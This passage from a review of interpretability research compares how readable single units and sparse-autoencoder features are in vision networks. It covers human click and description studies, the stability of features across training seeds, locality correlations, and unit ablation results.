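| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

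By that measure the networks are nearly tied, so the reversal depends on the method of correction. The control does show that a three-point difference between networks in this test is too small to interpret. It also shows that 50% is the wrong baseline and that the right one has to be measured for each network.

### Units against learned directions

The methods for displaying a unit also work for a sparse autoencoder. People can rank photographs by one component $z_i$ of its code instead of by a unit's activation, or use gradient ascent to increase $z_i$. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.8 times the amount of "snout" in an image plus 0.6 times the amount of "car". Its top photographs will be a mixture of dogs and cars. If the autoencoder has found one direction for "snout" and another for "car", each direction has its own top photographs, and both sets are easy to name.

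Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs distributed representations*, tested whether people benefit. They used non-negative matrix factorization, an older relative of the sparse autoencoder, which approximates a table of activations as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries. For each of about 80 units, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most, learned ten directions from the activations, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants then took the forced-choice test with either the unit or the direction. In the last two experiments, the weakly activating references showed the same kinds of object as the strongly activating ones, to make elimination harder:

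| Experiment | Participants | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched objects | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched objects | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People scored higher with directions than with units every time. Assuming they guessed evenly when they didn't know the answer, people in the second experiment knew about 70% of the answers with directions and 52% with units. Scores for directions rose with depth in both networks, while scores for units showed no significant trend.

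ResNet-50 and VGG16 were equally readable when compared by single units, but ResNet-50 was 3.6 points ahead when they were compared by directions. Its directions were spread over more units, which fits the idea that it relies more on superposition and that looking at its units one at a time makes it seem less readable than it is.

Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers chose the directions. Each direction represents the most common pattern among a unit's top photographs, so its top photographs are likely to look more alike than the unit's do. A clear picture of one pattern also leaves out the rest of the unit's behaviour. The researchers concede that matching the objects only partly prevented people from answering by elimination.

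Evidence for sparse autoencoders is mixed. In an exploratory comparison using the automated score, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference between the original units and the features from two kinds of autoencoder. But *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that in vision transformers, raters judged autoencoder features more interpretable than units in every layer. The raters, who included 16 people from outside the field, didn't know which were features and which were units. Features in the middle layers, such as the narrow space between two objects, were the hardest to interpret. However, the raters only judged how interpretable the features seemed, and did not have to predict anything.

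### New curve detectors in an old network

GoogLeNet, or InceptionV1, is a good network for trying sparse autoencoders because researchers already know many of its units well. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders on five of the network's early layers. When she tested the resulting features with drawings of curves, some matched the known curve units and others responded to orientations that no single unit covered.

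The autoencoders also split up some confusing units. One unit responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoders split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake. She trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties, and the feature for both orientations became weaker while the other two became stronger. That supports her suspicion, but it also means that a setting chosen by the researcher affects which features people see. She presents her results as examples rather than a systematic test.

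Even a learned direction may show only part of a feature. The layers of InceptionV1 consist of parallel branches, and Gorton first trained her autoencoders on one branch at a time. When she later included all the branches, she found that many features were spread across them. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also gives examples of features spread across layers.

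### Directions that change from run to run

Barez and colleagues raise the more basic objection that many learned features don't recur in a second training run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. They recommend treating a set of learned features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model truly uses.

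*Aligned Training* (2026) reports a method that makes dictionaries trained from different random seeds more similar. It also attributes the apparent stability of an earlier method, the archetypal autoencoder, to runs that started from the same initial values.

The disagreement may matter less than one would expect from the 30% figure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The other features have little effect individually, but together they cover low-dimensional subspaces that do recur.

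Two dictionaries can describe the same circle of features without sharing any directions. Suppose a layer represents a curve's orientation as a point on a circle. One dictionary might place directions at 0°, 60°, 120° and so on, and another at 30°, 90°, 150° and so on. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that GoogLeNet's curve units read from a single continuous curve manifold, a smooth surface of possible activations. Their method learns blocks of directions instead of single ones. The length of a block's activation shows whether the feature is present, and its position within the block shows which variety it is. In a heatmap for a "rabbit face" block, different colours mark the nose and the eyes.

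If this is right, ten pictures of curve detectors are ten samples from one feature, and someone who studies each picture separately could miss what connects them. Fel and colleagues argue for blocks mainly by showing that they describe activations more compactly, but this doesn't establish whether people find blocks easier to understand.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues dropped the forced choice in their main 2026 study so that people could not answer by elimination. They compared six vision transformers, all the same size except the smaller ViT-S. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned from labelled images, DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. For each model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer, took one photograph from each of 559 categories, and selected the three features that contributed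 most to each photograph's classification.

Participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where the feature fired in those photographs. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph, or described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence. After quality checks, the analysis included about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

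To score a click, the researchers find the share $p$ of the heatmap's pixels with values lower than the clicked pixel's, and the share $p_\mu$ with values lower than the heatmap's mean. A click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5, a click on the brightest pixel scores 1 and a click on the darkest scores 0. Between these points, the score rises linearly with $p$. For example, if $p_\mu$ is 0.80 and $p$ is 0.95, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.15/0.20) = 0.875.

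Random clicks score $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$ on average, which is 0.35 in this example rather than the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues describe as chance. $p_\mu$ tends to be larger for more concentrated heatmaps, so the scale is somewhat strict for features that fire in small areas.

For the descriptions, "plausibility" is the similarity, as measured by CLIP, between a description and crops from the nine photographs, with a chance level of 0.19. "Agreement" is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. The last column of the table gives the share of features with a reasonably close match in a second autoencoder, trained with another seed:

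| Model | Clicks (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 64.6% |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 80.4% |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 83.7% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 50.7% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 50.1% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 76.6% |

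ViT-B beat all four of the newer models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Counting only the features that recur changed no model's click score by more than 3.3 points, so unstable dictionaries don't explain ViT-B's lead. ViT-B still came first and SigLIP last among the models of that size when six other judges replaced CLIP, which could have favoured some models.

The setup may have helped the two models trained on labels. The photographs, the autoencoders' training data and the choice of features all came from ImageNet and its categories, which suit models trained to name objects. People can also do fairly well by guessing that the main object is the right place to click. Testing a group without showing them any references would show how much of each score comes from such guesses.

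People's confidence that they understand a display is poor evidence that they have learned anything from it, and ratings of how interpretable features seem have the same weakness. People were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). In the 2023 experiment, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that more confident answers were more often right for nearly every network when people saw photographs, but for at most two networks when they saw synthetic images.

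The ranking doesn't apply to convolutional networks, since none of these six models is one. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes an early transformer feature that, unlike a convolutional filter, responds to a corner only when the corner fits inside one patch. It also reports similarities between the two kinds of network, including curve detectors that together cover all orientations and a progression from colours in early layers to objects in late ones. The clicking test should work just as well on convolutional networks, because it needs only a feature and a heatmap.

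### What the readable models have in common

Colin and colleagues looked for properties that could explain the ranking. The best candidate was locality, meaning how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, they measured it as

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

This measure is 0 if all pixels are equal and 1 if only one is active. With four pixels, (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.59. The score doesn't depend on where the active pixels are, so two at opposite corners get the same locality score as two neighbours.

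Across the six models, locality correlated with the click score at 0.91, with plausibility at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82. This makes sense, since a feature that marks an ear should be easier to identify than one that marks half the scene. But the locality measure, the click scores and the location of the plausibility crops all came from the same type of heatmap, so some of the correlation could come from the heatmaps themselves. Agreement between descriptions is the most independent of the three measures and has the weakest correlation with locality. A second measure of locality, based on how well the heatmaps compress, was significantly related only to agreement.

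In their 2023 study, however, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no reliable relation between concentrated activation and readability. They studied individual units instead of learned directions and used the forced choice, so the two results can both be correct, but locality is not yet an established cause of readability.

The other candidate is coarse agreement with human categories, for instance whether a model treats a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. This agreement correlated with all three measures at about 0.85 on one collection of human judgements, but on another the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not significant. Readability was not significantly related to agreement about fine differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, or to whether a model attended to the same parts of an image as people. Perhaps people can more easily name a feature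 that groups things they already consider similar.

These findings are tentative because they come from only six models. Colin and colleagues report 33 correlations between a property of the models and a measure of readability, and seven are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce one or two, and the seven aren't independent because the measures overlap. The models that score high on locality may also share some other property that matters more.

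Six models are also too few to show that a relation is absent. Colin and colleagues conclude that readability is unrelated to performance, but their correlations with classification accuracy are between −0.48 and −0.60, and one with segmentation (outlining objects) is −0.77. The automated score gave a correlation of −0.54 across 835 networks, which is hard to dismiss as chance. Both results may well reflect the same tendency for better models to be slightly harder to read.

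DINOv3's results suggest that the trade-off can be avoided. Its training objective includes a term that explicitly encourages local features, and it scored almost nine points higher on clicks than DINOv2 while being one of the most capable models in the study. The two models also differ in other ways, so a proper test would be to train the same network with and without that term.

### Whether readable units matter more

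It would be convenient if the units that people can understand were also the ones a network depends on most. Ari Morcos and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2018, using class selectivity as the measure of how meaningful a unit looks:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. When they disabled units, selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the network lost.

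Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied the same year that disabling one unit barely changed overall accuracy but could seriously reduce accuracy on particular classes, and that the unit's selectivity helped predict this harm. Matthew Leavitt and Morcos later trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, and could reduce it considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. Selective units therefore help some networks with some classes, but a network can often work without them.

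However, a unit can be easy to understand without being specific to any class. GoogLeNet's curve detectors respond to clocks, cups and many other things, yet they are among the best understood units in any network.

The first version of *Local vs distributed representations* concluded that networks rely more on learned directions than on units, but the 2026 revision gives weaker evidence for this. It sets each unit or direction to zero and measures the drop in the class score. It found no significant difference in ResNet-50 and a small advantage for directions in VGG16. So in these two networks, people can study directions, which are easier to understand, without choosing features that matter less to the class score.

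The difference is larger for groups of features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measures how much of a class score remains when only a limited set of features or units keeps its normal activation. In a transformer trained on labels, the share averaged over sets of different sizes was 94.1% for autoencoder features and 61.4% for units. In CLIP, it was 82.3% and 32.4%. Someone who wants to understand a decision in these models can therefore look at far fewer pictures if the pictures show autoencoder features instead of units. But the method chose features for their estimated effect on the output, not their readability, so the important ones may still include some that nobody can name.
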